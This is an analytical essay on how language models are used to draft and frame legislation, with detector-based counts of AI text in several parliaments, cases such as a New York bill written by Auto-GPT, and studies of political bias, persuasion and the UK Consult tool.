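ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so practically all the British statements from 2021 must be human, yet the paragraph test flagged 2.35% of them as machine-written. That figure is an estimate of the test's false-positive rate, the share of human texts it wrongly flags, and can be used to correct the later figures.

Take 1,000 British statements from 2026, of which the test flags about 155. Suppose that *x* of them really contain machine-written paragraphs and that the test catches them all. It will also flag 2.35% of the others by mistake, so

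*x* + 0.0235 × (1,000 − *x*) = 154.5,

which gives *x* = 134. The corrected share is 13.4%, about two percentage points below the raw one.

The same correction matters far more when AI use is rare. In 2023 the test flagged about 44 of every 1,000 ministers' statements, but the corrected estimate is 21, so more than half of the flags were wrong. If the 2022 rate is used as the baseline (ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year), the estimate falls to about 10. Reporting the uncorrected figure of 4% would therefore have overstated AI use by a factor of two to four.

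Missed texts make the estimate too low. If the test catches only four out of five statements with machine-written paragraphs, the share for 2026 rises from 13.4% to 16.9%. Suvanto and colleagues can measure false positives on old parliamentary texts, but they have no recent ones whose authors have admitted to using a model, so they have to estimate the miss rate from texts they generated themselves. Statements that members drafted with a model and then edited may be harder to catch. People who read a lot of chatbot prose may also start to write like it, which would cause false positives that a baseline from 2021 cannot reveal.

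### Speeches, questions and proposals

Journalists have mostly used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. In September 2026 The Economist reported that language models had drafted about one in ten of the words spoken in British parliamentary debates, up from almost none in 2024. It flagged speeches by Australian and Canadian members at three times the British rate. According to CityNews' *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026), the analysis covered contributions of more than 100 words, and the Canadian share was as high as 20% in late 2025.

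False positives are probably a minor problem in the British figure. Pangram's makers claim that the tool wrongly flags one human text in 24,000, and The Economist found that it flagged almost no speeches from before ChatGPT. Marsdal and Rødder (2026) report in *Pangram* that University of Chicago researchers independently tested the tool on 1,992 human texts from before 2020. It wrongly flagged none of the novel excerpts, blog posts or CVs, and 0.8 per thousand newspaper articles. That test is too small to confirm a rate as low as one in 24,000, and all the texts were in English.

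More than half of British MPs hardly use AI for speeches, according to The Economist, while Pangram flagged three-quarters of the contributions by Neil Shastri-Hurst, a Conservative. Many of the heavy users first entered Parliament in 2024. Ministers and party leaders, who have more speechwriters, rarely seem to use it. This is slightly at odds with the increase that Suvanto and colleagues found in written statements, which ministers also issue. But officials draft the statements, few people read them closely, and most of the flags concern single paragraphs. The finding on written statements may matter more for the policy agenda, because ministers have far more influence than new backbenchers over what a parliament votes on.

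The most common response from the British MPs identified as the heaviest AI users was surprise and denial. Some may have been untruthful, and the detector may have wrongly flagged others. Staff usually write the speeches, so an MP may also not know how one was produced. One MP who denied using AI at work told The Economist that he and his assistant have a running joke about how often the assistant's writing resembles a chatbot's.

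In the Netherlands, by contrast, all 68 politicians found to have delivered mostly machine-written texts acknowledged using AI, according to Anews. The weekly De Groene Amsterdammer and the investigative platform Investico had run speeches by all 150 members of the lower house through Pangram. The journalists looked only at opening statements in debates and left out texts with an estimated AI share below half. Omroep Brabant's *AI-teksten tijdens Kamerdebatten* puts the total at almost 300 contributions since 1 January 2026, in nearly two-thirds of debates, though other accounts give a longer period. The figure of 68 does not distinguish a member who did this once from Esmah Lahlah, who did it in four out of every five debates she took part in.

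Members' reasons for using AI fit the idea that it helps those with few staff. Joop's *Rechtse Kamerleden gebruiken massaal AI voor hun debatbijdragen* reports that the farmers' party BBB used AI for more than 30% of its texts. Its leader, Henk Vermeer, said AI is a very good tool for a small parliamentary group with a lot of work. But three other parties, including the small pro-European party Volt, had no texts flagged for AI use, so size doesn't fully explain the pattern.

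The finding closest to policymaking comes from Norway, where The Economist wrote that a third of the laws proposed in parliament contained AI text. The claim goes back to a count by the newspaper *Aftenposten*, which the technology site kode24 summarised (Rognsvåg, 2026). Of 325 proposals by members over the past year, the AI detector Pangram flagged 112 as containing machine-written text and five as entirely machine-written.

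Calling these proposals laws is misleading. In Stortinget's *Representantforslag 249 S*, for example, a proposal from that session about AI and copyright, members ask the government to propose a statute and do not draft one themselves. Proposals like this come earlier than a bill, when members are still trying to get the government to take up a problem, so the Norwegian count is more relevant to problem framing than a count of bills would be. Nobody has published a false-positive rate for Norwegian parliamentary texts, but even if Pangram wrongly flagged 5% of human proposals, a far higher rate than its record in English, the corrected share would still be 31%.

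Members also submitted a record 324 proposals in the session, up from 268 in the one before and fewer than 200 a year in the early 2000s (Nygård-Hansen, 2026, *Bruker KI til å avsløre om KI har skrevet politikken*). One would expect an increase like this, 21% in one year, if AI made proposals easier to write. However, the numbers were already rising before language models existed, and this was the first session after an election, when new members have campaign promises to act on. It would help to know whether the members who set off the detector most often also account for most of the increase.

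A single member can also raise a problem without a majority by putting questions to ministers. Anews cites a separate investigation by the Dutch broadcaster NOS, which found that members had used AI to help with about a quarter of written parliamentary questions. In November 2026, Dagen's *KI-detektor* (2026) reported that Pangram had flagged both questions to the Norwegian parliament and ministers' answers, and had rated some of the answers 100% machine-written.

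### Why a detector cannot identify who chose the subject

Such counts don't show whether a person or an AI chose a text's subject. Every machine-written text in the training set that Suvanto and colleagues used for their classifier began as a summary of a human-written one. The classifier is correct to flag these texts as machine-written, even though a politician had already chosen their subjects and main points.

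In 2023, Congressman Ted Lieu had ChatGPT write a resolution supporting Congress's focus on AI, as McQue recounts in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* Lieu already knew what he wanted the resolution to support. The same year, the office of New York State Assembly member Clyde Vanel told an AI system to look for a gap in state law and write a bill to fill it. The two texts would look much the same to a detector of AI-written text, although only Vanel's office left it to the system to find the problem.

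Detectors can just as easily miss AI's influence. A member who asks a chatbot what to do about rents, picks its second suggestion and writes the proposal herself will pass any detector, even though the idea came from the chatbot. Counts based on detectors could therefore greatly overstate or understate how often AI has influenced the choice of a problem, and more accurate detectors would not fix this.

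Nygård-Hansen similarly argues of the Norwegian count that using a language model to structure a proposal that follows established party policy is no different in principle from asking a communications adviser to help with the outline. It would be serious if the positions and priorities came from the machine, but a detector cannot show whether they did. One of the five proposals that Pangram marked as entirely machine-written came from the Socialist Left Party. It called for better labelling of AI-generated content but was not labelled itself. Mirell Høyer-Berntsen, one of its sponsors, told Aftenposten that the party had used AI only to rework information based on its existing policy and the message it wanted.

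Anyone can partly check that defence by comparing the proposal with the party's earlier programmes. If the demands were already there, the model did not supply them. If some demands first appear in the proposal, the next step would be to ask for the prompts and drafts. No one appears to have done this for the 112 Norwegian proposals.

### From polishing a speech to finding a gap in the law

Cases where users have described their methods are more informative, but there are few of them, and most of the users had an interest in sounding careful. The table orders these cases roughly by how early in the policy process the system was used.

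| Case | What the system does | Who set the goal | Who could reject the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch and Norwegian members | Shortens and rearranges texts | The member or party | The member |
| Monique Priestley, Vermont | States a bill's underlying problem, finds similar laws | Priestley | Priestley, then the legislature |
| Ulf Kristersson, Sweden | Gives a second opinion | Kristersson | Kristersson |
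| US Department of Transportation (planned) | Drafts text for regulations | The administration | Officials, then the courts |
| Virginia | Searches for rules to simplify | The governor | Officials under the governor |
| Kazakhstan | Assesses a problem, helps draft measures | Deputies, by their own account | Deputies |
| Clyde Vanel, New York | Looks for a gap in the law, writes a bill | Vanel's office, in general terms | The office, then the legislature |

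In each of these cases, people set the goal and could reject the result. But the goals range from very specific to extremely vague, and the people who can reject the result often see only what the system produced.

### Polishing and summarising

The Dutch members told the journalists that they mainly used AI to improve sentences, shorten texts and refine arguments. Lahlah said she based her speeches on conversations during work visits, and used AI because it was hard to fit people's stories into a few minutes. Shortening those stories means leaving some things out, which can change the problem a speech presents. Suppose she had notes on six tenants, and the model kept the two who were waiting for a new flat but dropped the four who could not afford their rent. Her speech would then present a shortage of homes instead of a problem with rents, even though all of it came from her visits. She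 could easily notice the omission and put the four back because she had met them, but a colleague who knew only the final speech could not.

Another Dutch member, René Claassen, complained to De Groene Amsterdammer that AI is very left-wing and that his group has to correct it. His complaint suggests that the model does more than fix sentences, since that alone would leave little political content to correct.

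Several parliaments are building AI tools for legislative work into their own systems. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an Italian project that summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards. New Zealand's drafting office has tested AI for first drafts of the notes that explain a bill clause by clause. By the time these tools are used, somebody has already chosen the problem and the remedy. But members who are short of time may read the notes instead of the bill, so an omission in the notes can still change what they think they are voting on.

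### Stating the problem and suggesting a model law

Monique Priestley, a Democratic member of the Vermont House of Representatives, told McQue that she regularly uses language models. Like most members in Vermont, she has no office or paid staff. Among other things, she uses the models to reduce a long bill to a few sentences that state the underlying problem and how the bill addresses it. She gives these summaries to colleagues whose support she wants.

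Summarizing a bill is plainly problem framing, even though it happens after the bill exists. Priestley knows which problem she meant to solve and can correct a summary that gets it wrong, but her colleagues are less able to. If the bill is about agencies that share personal data deliberately, and the summary describes it as a response to leaks caused by careless officials, a colleague who reads only the summary will support or oppose the wrong thing.

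Priestley's research may have influenced policy more than her summaries did. She used AI tools to examine how other states protect the data they hold about people. They led her to a Californian law, and she asked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, whether it had worked on that law. She then introduced a bill based on California's. Priestley had picked the problem herself, but the AI helped determine which remedy Vermont would consider. If a lawyer wrote the bill, an AI-text detector would not reveal that influence.

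The tool's influence was limited because Priestley consulted an organisation with its own knowledge of the subject and, she says, always runs her proposals by another person. She also sees a danger in legislators using chatbots, because legislators are usually trying to build a case for something and chatbots tend to confirm what their users think. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that language models have learned from existing laws, so they may push lawmakers towards what others have done. That was useful to Priestley, who was looking for a precedent, but a legislator who wants to try something no state has done will get less help.

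In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper Dagens industri that he often consulted chatbots for a second opinion, for instance to ask what others had done and whether to think the exact opposite. Suvanto and colleagues cite coverage of his remarks as an example of politicians being criticized for using such tools.

Kristersson asked the chatbot for a second opinion, so he had presumably already chosen the subject. Asking whether the opposite might be right is also a sensible protection against a narrow frame, because a prime minister surrounded by loyal advisers may not hear that question from anyone else. But the answer can make him drop an idea before he mentions it to the cabinet, which would be a nondecision that no one else could study or reverse. When a civil servant advises against a proposal, colleagues can usually find out what she said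 and argue with her.

### Rules to write and rules to cut

Many of the rules that bind citizens are regulations, which ministries and agencies write under powers a legislature has given them. According to an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, summarised by Stokel-Walker, the US federal government plans to use Gemini to speed up deregulation. Daniel Cohen, a lawyer at the Department of Transportation, described uses such as drafting supporting text for new rules.

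Supporting text usually explains why a rule is needed, so it states a problem. In the plan as reported, officials want fewer rules and use the system to help justify particular changes. As in Kingdon's account, the solution comes before the problem. Agencies worked this way long before AI, but they had to spend staff time on each justification.

Congress does not normally vote on such rules, so the main outside checks are public comments and lawsuits. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Stokel-Walker that a judge can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency skips required procedures. Opponents can therefore challenge careless drafting in court, but lawsuits are less useful against a poor choice of problem. A judge can fault an agency's reasons for loosening a safety rule but will seldom order it to work on a different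 danger.

Virginia has used AI at an earlier stage than drafting, to find rules that might need changing. In July 2025 the governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered all state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies, a company founded that year. McQue reports that the software scans existing regulations and guidance documents for ways to streamline them, as part of an effort to reduce regulation by a third.

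Here, the governor chose the general problem, too much regulation, and the software looks for instances of it. He set that goal publicly, so voters could judge him for it. But the order in which officials consider individual rules now depends partly on what the software picks out. A scan for long, duplicated or outdated passages will find many candidates for cutting, but it won't list hazards that no rule covers, because nobody asked it to. A tenants' union might think the state's main problem is the lack of a rule on damp flats, which this search could miss for years.

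The software can only suggest repeals, and state officials can reject its suggestions. But they work for a governor who wants to cut a third of the rules, so they have more reason to accept a doubtful suggestion than to defend a little-known rule. Their review would be a stronger safeguard if someone who benefits from the rule, such as a patients' group, learned of the suggestion before the agency decided.

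### Asking a system to find the problem

Kazakhstan's parliament, the Qurultay, has built a system intended to cover every stage of lawmaking, which is still in pilot testing. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan drafts its first bill using AI-Quryltai platform* describes five areas of work. The first begins with identifying public problems by analysing citizens' appeals, statistics, research and court cases. The others are legal drafting, review for corruption risks and inconsistencies, predicting a law's effects, and monitoring it after it passes.

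The platform's first product is a bill on children's digital safety. It assessed children's online safety for the drafters, using citizens' appeals and concerns raised by parents and experts. A legal model with a database of more than 800,000 legal acts then helped with the text. Dinara Zakiyeva, a deputy speaker and co-author of the bill, said the platform also helped develop the measures, including compulsory parental controls and a duty for online platforms to label and verify apps and games. The drafters ended up with more than 120 amendments.

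Yekaterina Smyshlyayeva, the deputy who heads the parliament's AI laboratory, said that AI does not determine the substance of policy. Zakiyeva's description casts some doubt on this, because the same system assessed the problem, helped to choose the remedies and worked on the text. A mistake in the assessment could therefore carry through to the remedies and the text. For example, if the appeals it analysed came mostly from worried parents, the bill would reflect the parents' fears more than teenagers' experiences.

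Qazinform is a state news agency, and Kazakhstan is not an established democracy. In a parliament with a strong opposition, some members would want to know which appeals the system had counted and which it had ignored. Kazakhstan's parliament lacks such an opposition, so the deputies who can reject the result are largely the same people who are promoting the system. The case shows that a parliament can build such a tool, but it is weak evidence of how the tool would work where parties compete to define problems.

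Vanel's office seems to be the only one that has asked an AI system to find a policy problem with almost no guidance. According to Gizmodo's *NY Lawmaker Uses AI to Write Housing Bill*, his staff used Auto-GPT, a program that breaks a large task into steps and has ChatGPT carry them out. They told it to research New York law, find a gap, and write a bill and the memorandum justifying it. The run took a few hours, cost a few dollars, and produced several bills. The office considered one of them, about loopholes in the state's gun laws, too technical.

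Vanel's 2023 bill would have required landlords to give tenants a copy of their lease on request, up to twice a year. It had no means of enforcement and applied only to landlords who had a copy themselves. It went to the Assembly's housing committee in May, with a note disclosing that AI had researched and written the bill and its memorandum and that people had reviewed them. Tenants' groups and housing lawyers told The New York Times that few of them considered access to leases an important issue. That same year, a proposal to limit evictions and steep rent increases, which did have organised support, had failed to get into the state budget.

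Staff had a good deal of control even here, since they wrote the instruction, compared several drafts and chose one. In effect they set the agenda, but from options that Auto-GPT had written and nobody outside the office had proposed. A bill that no tenant requested also leaves less committee time for other housing proposals.

Vanel's office knew that lease copies were not a priority for tenants' groups, but thought the AI had found something other people had missed. That is possible, because tenants who have lost their copy of the lease, like the school administrators of Springdale, may have a grievance that nobody has voiced. Still, housing lawyers meet many such tenants, and the lawyers' lack of interest counts against the idea. The program had searched New York law, where it could find that a right was missing, but someone would have had to ask tenants whether they wanted that right or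 would rather have had protection from rent increases.

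## Do language models favour some problems and framings over others?

The New York lease bill came from a single search by Auto-GPT, so it may have been a fluke. Researchers test models for consistent tendencies by sending them the same kind of request hundreds or thousands of times and looking for patterns in the answers.

Studies of political bias in language models often mix three things: which problems a model raises, how it explains them, and which side it takes on an existing proposal. Suppose two models both write favourably about helping tenants, but one attributes high rents to a shortage of homes and the other to landlords. A study that measured only which side they took would give them the same score, yet committees that relied on different models would end up with different bills. Most research measures which side a model takes, probably because that is easiest to score.

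### Which problems get the money

Dividing a budget is a good test of priorities, because money for one problem can't go to another. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) compared how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 divided the social budgets of Spain and Germany. Each model produced six budgets per country, for a total of 48. Each model was told to act as a public policy expert and given the size of the budget and a description of the country's main difficulties, which for Spain included youth unemployment of about 28%, a housing crisis and an ageing population. It had to split the money among twelve areas, subdivided into 72 categories, and give a reason for each amount.

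| Area | Average of the four models | Usual share of European social spending |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 14–15% | 40–45% |
| Health | about 19% | 25–30% |
| Family and children | about 6% | 8–10% |
| Employment | about 11% | 5–6% |
| Housing | 8–9% | 1–3% |

The table exaggerates the gap for pensions, because the European figures leave out education, which the models also had to fund. If education and the other extra areas deserved 30% of the budget, pensions at their usual share of the remainder would get about 30% of the whole budget, which is still twice what the models gave them. The gap isn't necessarily a mistake, because existing budgets are the result of past politics and a government may well want to spend more on housing.

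But a legislator who accepted one of these default budgets would have left out much of what Spain already spends on pensions. The Spanish prompt set the budget at $390 billion, or about 26% of GDP. Spain's pensions cost about 12.6% of GDP, which is $189 billion on the same scale. GPT-4o allocated 7.9% of the budget, about $31 billion, to pensions and older people, omitting roughly five-sixths of current pension spending. Claude allocated the most of the four models, but its plan still omitted nearly half.

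Any finance ministry would notice an omission that large. Smaller ones are easier to overlook, and some come from the person who writes the prompt. Disability benefits account for 6–8% of European social spending, but the researchers' list of twelve areas had no heading for disability. A legislator's adviser who pastes last year's headings into a prompt likewise sets part of the agenda before the model writes anything.

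Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models reflect public debate rather than public spending. People write a lot about the housing crisis and youth unemployment, and much less about regular monthly pension payments. This is plausible, but the Spanish prompt mentioned housing and youth unemployment, which may have been enough to raise both. However, the prompt also mentioned ageing, and pensions stayed low.

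The study's claim about sensitive topics is weaker. Categories such as care for unaccompanied migrant children consistently got no more than 1% of the budget. But an even split across all 72 categories would give each only 1.4%, and the paper doesn't report actual spending on them.

An adviser who asks a model only once may also get an unusual answer. The share DeepSeek gave to health in Spain ranged from 7% to 24% across six identical requests, a difference of more than $60 billion.

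### Reasons that nobody gave

A bill in the Romanian parliament comes with an official memorandum that formally frames the problem by explaining why the change is needed. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, tested whether models could supply such explanations. They gave six models descriptions of the legal changes in 15 legislative proposals, without the memoranda, and asked for the most likely justification for each. Each model answered five times per proposal. Another language model then compared the 450 answers with the official memoranda and scored them from 1 to 5.

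Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged just over 4.6 for overall closeness, while three of Meta's Llama models scored between 3.75 and 4.0. Scores also varied by type of bill, averaging 4.53 across all models for bills that carried out EU directives or changed procedures, but 3.93 for one that set aside money for a particular religious institution.

For bills of the second kind, the models wrote plausible reasons that had little to do with the actual ones. Suppose deputies fund a monastery because their party promised it to local voters. A model given only the text of the bill might justify the funding as support for heritage and tourism. A member who reads this will argue about whether the monastery attracts tourists, when she might otherwise have objected to the promise.

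Some of the inventions were factual errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4.45 for covering the right arguments but 4.09 for factual accuracy, and its errors included made-up article numbers and wrong dates. Such errors are hard to spot in a text that has the structure and vocabulary of an official memorandum.

Lucau and Voicu conclude that invented content is a greater danger to legislators than a stable ideological lean. They didn't measure lean, though, so this conclusion is a judgement about what they saw. The scores are also rough, because the judging model never gave less than 3 and tended to score longer answers higher. The three highest-scoring models wrote about twice as much as the others.

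A high score also means that the model has reproduced the frame of the bill's sponsors, because the memorandum contains the reasons they chose to publish. An opposition member who wants to know what the sponsors left out would get little help from an answer that scored a perfect 5. The models did best on EU directives, where officials in Brussels had already described the problem at length.

### Which side the text takes

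*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of which sides language models take on issues. It defines issue bias as a consistent tendency to take a particular stance, which is narrower than a tendency to stress certain topics or causes. Earlier tests mostly used multiple-choice questions, which few people ask a chatbot, so Röttger and colleagues built theirs from real requests.

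The researchers started with 1.77 million opening messages that users had sent to chatbots and narrowed these down to about 32,000 on political matters. From these they drew 212 issues, such as the regulation of AI. About 8,700 of the messages asked for help with writing, and annotators turned these into 3,916 templates by removing the subject and any slant. They left everything else unchanged, including typos such as "poeem". Each issue had a neutral version ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one. Combining every template with every version of each issue gives 2.49 million prompts, and the tests used 636,000 of them.

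Röttger and colleagues sent these prompts to eight models available in November 2024, five times each. Another model sorted the answers into six categories: only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral, mostly against, only against, and refusals. They counted a model as having a clear default on an issue if at least half of its answers to the neutral version fell into one category.

Every model had a clear default on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212. It was neutral on 69 of these and took a side on 111. Some of its positions are uncontroversial, since about 25 of the issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies. But GPT-4o-mini also consistently wrote in favour of cutting carbon emissions and using gender-inclusive language, both of which Americans disagree about, while staying neutral on the ethics of abortion.

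Users could usually override the default by asking for a side. GPT-4o-mini wrote mainly in favour on 167 issues when the prompt was positive and mainly against on 197 when it was negative. It often included a point for the other side, and it wrote purely negative texts on request less often for issues where its default was more favourable.

For 20 issues, Röttger and colleagues also compared the models' opinions with those of American voters on iSideWith, a website where volunteers answer political questions. On a scale from −1 to 1, the models were on average about 0.3 away from Democrats and 0.8 away from Republicans. The issues may not be representative of American politics, and the volunteers may not be representative of American voters.

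Users chose the subject in all of these prompts, so IssueBench can't show which problems a model would raise without being given a subject. It also reveals little about which causes a model attributes problems to. For example, helping the homeless was one of the issues GPT-4o-mini wrote about most favourably, but people who want to build more housing, cap rents or raise wages all share that goal.

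### The euro essay

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in Swedish with newer models before the September 2026 parliamentary election. They used 107 policy propositions (97 from online voter guides) and 77 translated IssueBench templates. In July and August they collected about 146,000 usable answers from Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Mistral, GPT and Grok.

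The models differed more this time. GPT's default was neutral on 77 propositions and one-sidedly favourable on two, while Grok's was one-sidedly favourable on 50 and DeepSeek's on 38. No model had a default against any proposition, even though the propositions pointed in different political directions.

The most likely explanation is the wording of the prompts. One supposedly neutral prompt asked for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and any essay that follows that instruction will argue in favour. Two propositions on gender show the same effect. On a scale from −2 to +2, the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 for introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 for repealing the Gender Recognition Act, though few people would support both. The models seem to have partly gone along with whatever the prompt proposed, as they would with a legislator who typed in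 the title of her own bill.

Grok opposed the third legal gender (−0.46) and strongly supported the repeal (+1.92), which are consistent positions. It was also more favourable than the other models to deporting people with dual citizenship and to making teachers and health workers report undocumented migrants.

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. The distances are also hard to interpret. The study coded each party's position on a proposition as −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a model that wrote only neutral text would be between 1 and 2 points away from every party on average, and all 48 distances fall in that range. Bruinsma and colleagues have not yet finished checking the automatic scoring against human judgement.

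### Training text, tuning and wording

A language model first learns from a large body of text, and what that text covers affects what the model can write. Lucau and Voicu attribute the invented reasons to this. The text includes many explanations of EU directives, but probably nothing about why a few deputies wanted to fund one religious institution. The text can also influence which positions a model's writing favours. In IssueBench, the Chinese-made Qwen model mostly wrote favourably about China's political system, unlike the American models, although later tuning by Qwen's developer could also explain this.

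After this first stage, developers tune the model with examples and ratings of good answers. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the effects of the two stages by giving American survey questions to three models before and after tuning. On a scale where strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4, two of the models scored near the centre before tuning, and the third scored moderately Democratic. After tuning, all three scored about −2.75.

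Developers may not have intended this. Röttger and colleagues point out that a model may support same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to encourage fairness and kindness, rather than because Democrats support it. The result comes from only three model families and may not hold for others. It also concerns which side of an issue models take. Their sense of which problems are important could still come mostly from the training text, as Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán believe, but the budgets in that study can't settle whether it does because they came only from tuned models.

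A model's political leaning depends on the task as well as on the wording of the request, which is the only influence a legislator controls. Aldahoul and colleagues had about 40 models answer survey questions as American voters, and every model's answers put it on the Democratic side. When the same models voted on real bills as members of Congress, their positions were spread between the two parties. A bill's title and summary often don't show which vote is the liberal one, so a model has fewer political cues to follow.

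### When the models agree

Röttger and colleagues found that the eight models they tested had very similar defaults. They measured the difference between two models on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, and even the least similar pair averaged only 0.02. This difference is small but not negligible. Two models would differ by about that much if one wrote in favour of a proposal 60% of the time and the other 43%, and both wrote against it the rest of the time.

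This kind of agreement between models matters more than the lean of any one model. An adviser who knows that a model always recommends construction can ask it for the case for rent caps, or switch to a different model. But if no model mentions rent caps, a second model's answer will seem to confirm the first independently. Opponents are also more likely to notice a lean in a text they disagree with than a remedy missing from everyone's texts. And when all the models agree, their answers include no competing frame that could weaken the first.

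The budgets show that models from different countries do not necessarily set different priorities. Claude is American and DeepSeek is Chinese, yet their allocations for Spain had a correlation of 0.99, the highest of any pair. An office that used one to check the other would have found the same ranking of priorities. But correlation measures the pattern of spending, not the amounts. Claude gave pensions 25.6% and DeepSeek gave them 16.4%, a difference of about $36 billion.

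Aldahoul and colleagues found that language models differed in how often their answers leaned liberal or conservative, but leaned the same way on some issues. They took 1,019 political conversations that people had had with older GPT models and sent the users' questions to five newer models. A panel of three other models classified the answers as liberal, conservative or neutral. The panel rated about 81% of the original GPT answers neutral. It rated 30% of Mistral Large 3's answers liberal and 6% conservative, and 20% of Grok's liberal and 13% conservative. All five newer models leaned liberal on criminal justice, racial equality, economic inequality and the environment. The panel members often disagreed, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

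The Swedish results suggest that the models have become less alike. The position scores of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Mistral and GPT each had an average correlation of 0.77 to 0.82 with those of the other models, but Grok's average was only 0.63. OpenAI's small 2024 model wrote text favouring one side on more than half of the issues in IssueBench, while its 2026 model mostly wrote balanced text about Swedish issues. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but their results are a reason not to assume that findings about older models apply to current ones.

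Variety between models only helps if people use different ones, and a parliament that buys a single system for all its members gets that system's defaults. The evidence on agreement between models is also mostly about which side of an issue they favour. None of these studies compared the causes that different models gave for the same problem, which a committee would most need to know.

### Do users absorb the framing?

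A slanted draft does little harm unless it influences readers. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested for this influence by having people write with an AI assistant that favours one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those with a slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

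Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, confirmed the effect in two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. The assistant suggested how to continue texts on subjects including the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions, and the writers' attitudes moved towards the position the suggestions favoured. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, warnings about the bias didn't prevent the shift, and the suggestions moved people more than reading finished arguments did.

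*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) offers an explanation based on 19 interviews and records of 1,291 writing sessions. People who wrote with an assistant spent much of their time reading its suggestions and deciding whether to accept them, which left less time to come up with their own ideas. They didn't notice any influence and felt fully in control because they could always change the text. In Pettit's terms, they were editing a text that the assistant had authored.

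The experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues seems to contradict this. They showed each of 1,523 Americans four policy proposals on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. Most participants discussed a proposal with a chatbot for three minutes before supporting or opposing it. The researchers instructed some chatbots to argue for one side and chose others, which had no such instructions, because their answers on that topic leaned clearly liberal or conservative.

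The chatbots without instructions had no detectable effect (−0.2 percentage points), and the margin of error excluded any effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. Instructions to argue for a side added 10.6 points.

The two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to. The co-writing experiments used assistants that researchers had deliberately slanted, so they are best compared with the chatbots that had instructions, and both changed people's minds. Neither result shows that the ordinary lean of a commercial model has this effect. The experiments still differ in what participants were doing. Accepting a suggested sentence into one's own paragraph may have more effect than reading the same sentence in a chat, and co-writing is the more realistic case for an adviser who has to write a briefing.

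Even a firm null result on persuasion would not show whether language models affect framing. Aldahoul and colleagues gave participants a proposal and asked whether they supported it, so somebody had already chosen the problem and the remedy. A list of options that omits a rent cap can keep it from a vote without changing anybody's opinion. The closest test of framing is a 2024 experiment, described by Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, in which people divided a budget among four areas of government before and after talking to a model. Their budgets moved towards the model's slant, but the researchers had chosen the four areas and deliberately slanted the models.

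The participants in these experiments were mostly members of the public, not legislators. Legislators should be harder to sway because they have a party line, colleagues who will object and sometimes years of experience with the subject. But they also have less time per document than a paid participant with one paragraph to write. Aldahoul and colleagues found that being interested in politics did not reliably make people harder to influence. People did move less when the chatbot argued against their own party, but the researchers had predicted the opposite, and the finding needs to be replicated. If this holds for legislators, they will resist a slanted briefing on immigration or taxes, where each party has a settled position, and will be easier to influence on subjects where no party has one, such as copies of leases.

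## What happens when AI sorts what the public tells government?

Tenants could have told Clyde Vanel's office whether they wanted copies of their leases. The standard way for governments to ask is a public consultation, in which a department publishes a proposal or a set of questions and anyone may reply. The British government runs about 600 a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025). When a consultation is that large, the minister reads a report that lists the main themes and how many people raised each one, rather than every response.

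Choosing those themes frames the problem. Suppose 1,200 tenants write that their landlord raised the rent after they complained about mould. An analyst could file the letters under "rent levels", "damp and mould" or "retaliation against tenants". All three labels are accurate, but the first points the minister towards a rent cap, the second towards inspections, and the third towards a law protecting tenants who complain. People still have to make these choices when software proposes the list. When Scottish officials reviewed an AI-generated list in 2025, they split one theme about "all protected characteristics" into a separate theme for each characteristic, because they knew which decisions the analysis had to inform.

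### How Consult turns letters into themes

The Scottish officials were testing Consult, a tool built by the Incubator for AI, a unit inside the UK government. The official transparency record, DSIT's *Consult*, describes a chain of requests to a language model, which in May 2025 was OpenAI's GPT-4o:

1. The model expands each consultation question with background, so that the question makes sense on its own.
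2. It labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
3. It goes through the responses in batches, grouped by those labels, and lists the topics in each batch.
4. It merges the lists from all the batches into a much shorter one.
5. It rewords the topics neutrally, so that supporters and opponents of a proposal can fall under the same heading.
6. It compares every response with the final list and assigns as many topics as fit, with a reason for each.

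Officials can intervene at two points. Between the fifth and sixth steps, the policy team reviews the list and may add, merge, reword or delete themes. After the sixth step, reviewers can open a response, see which themes Consult has ticked, and change the ticks.

The middle steps matter most for framing. The merging step determines whether mould and rent increases count as one problem or two. The rewording step could turn "landlords punish tenants who complain" into "landlord and tenant relations", which is neutral but leaves out who is at fault. The published code, Incubator for AI's *ThemeFinder*, also includes an optional step that cuts the list to a target number of themes. An official who sets the target at 10 instead of 30 limits how many problems the minister will hear about, before anyone knows what those problems are.

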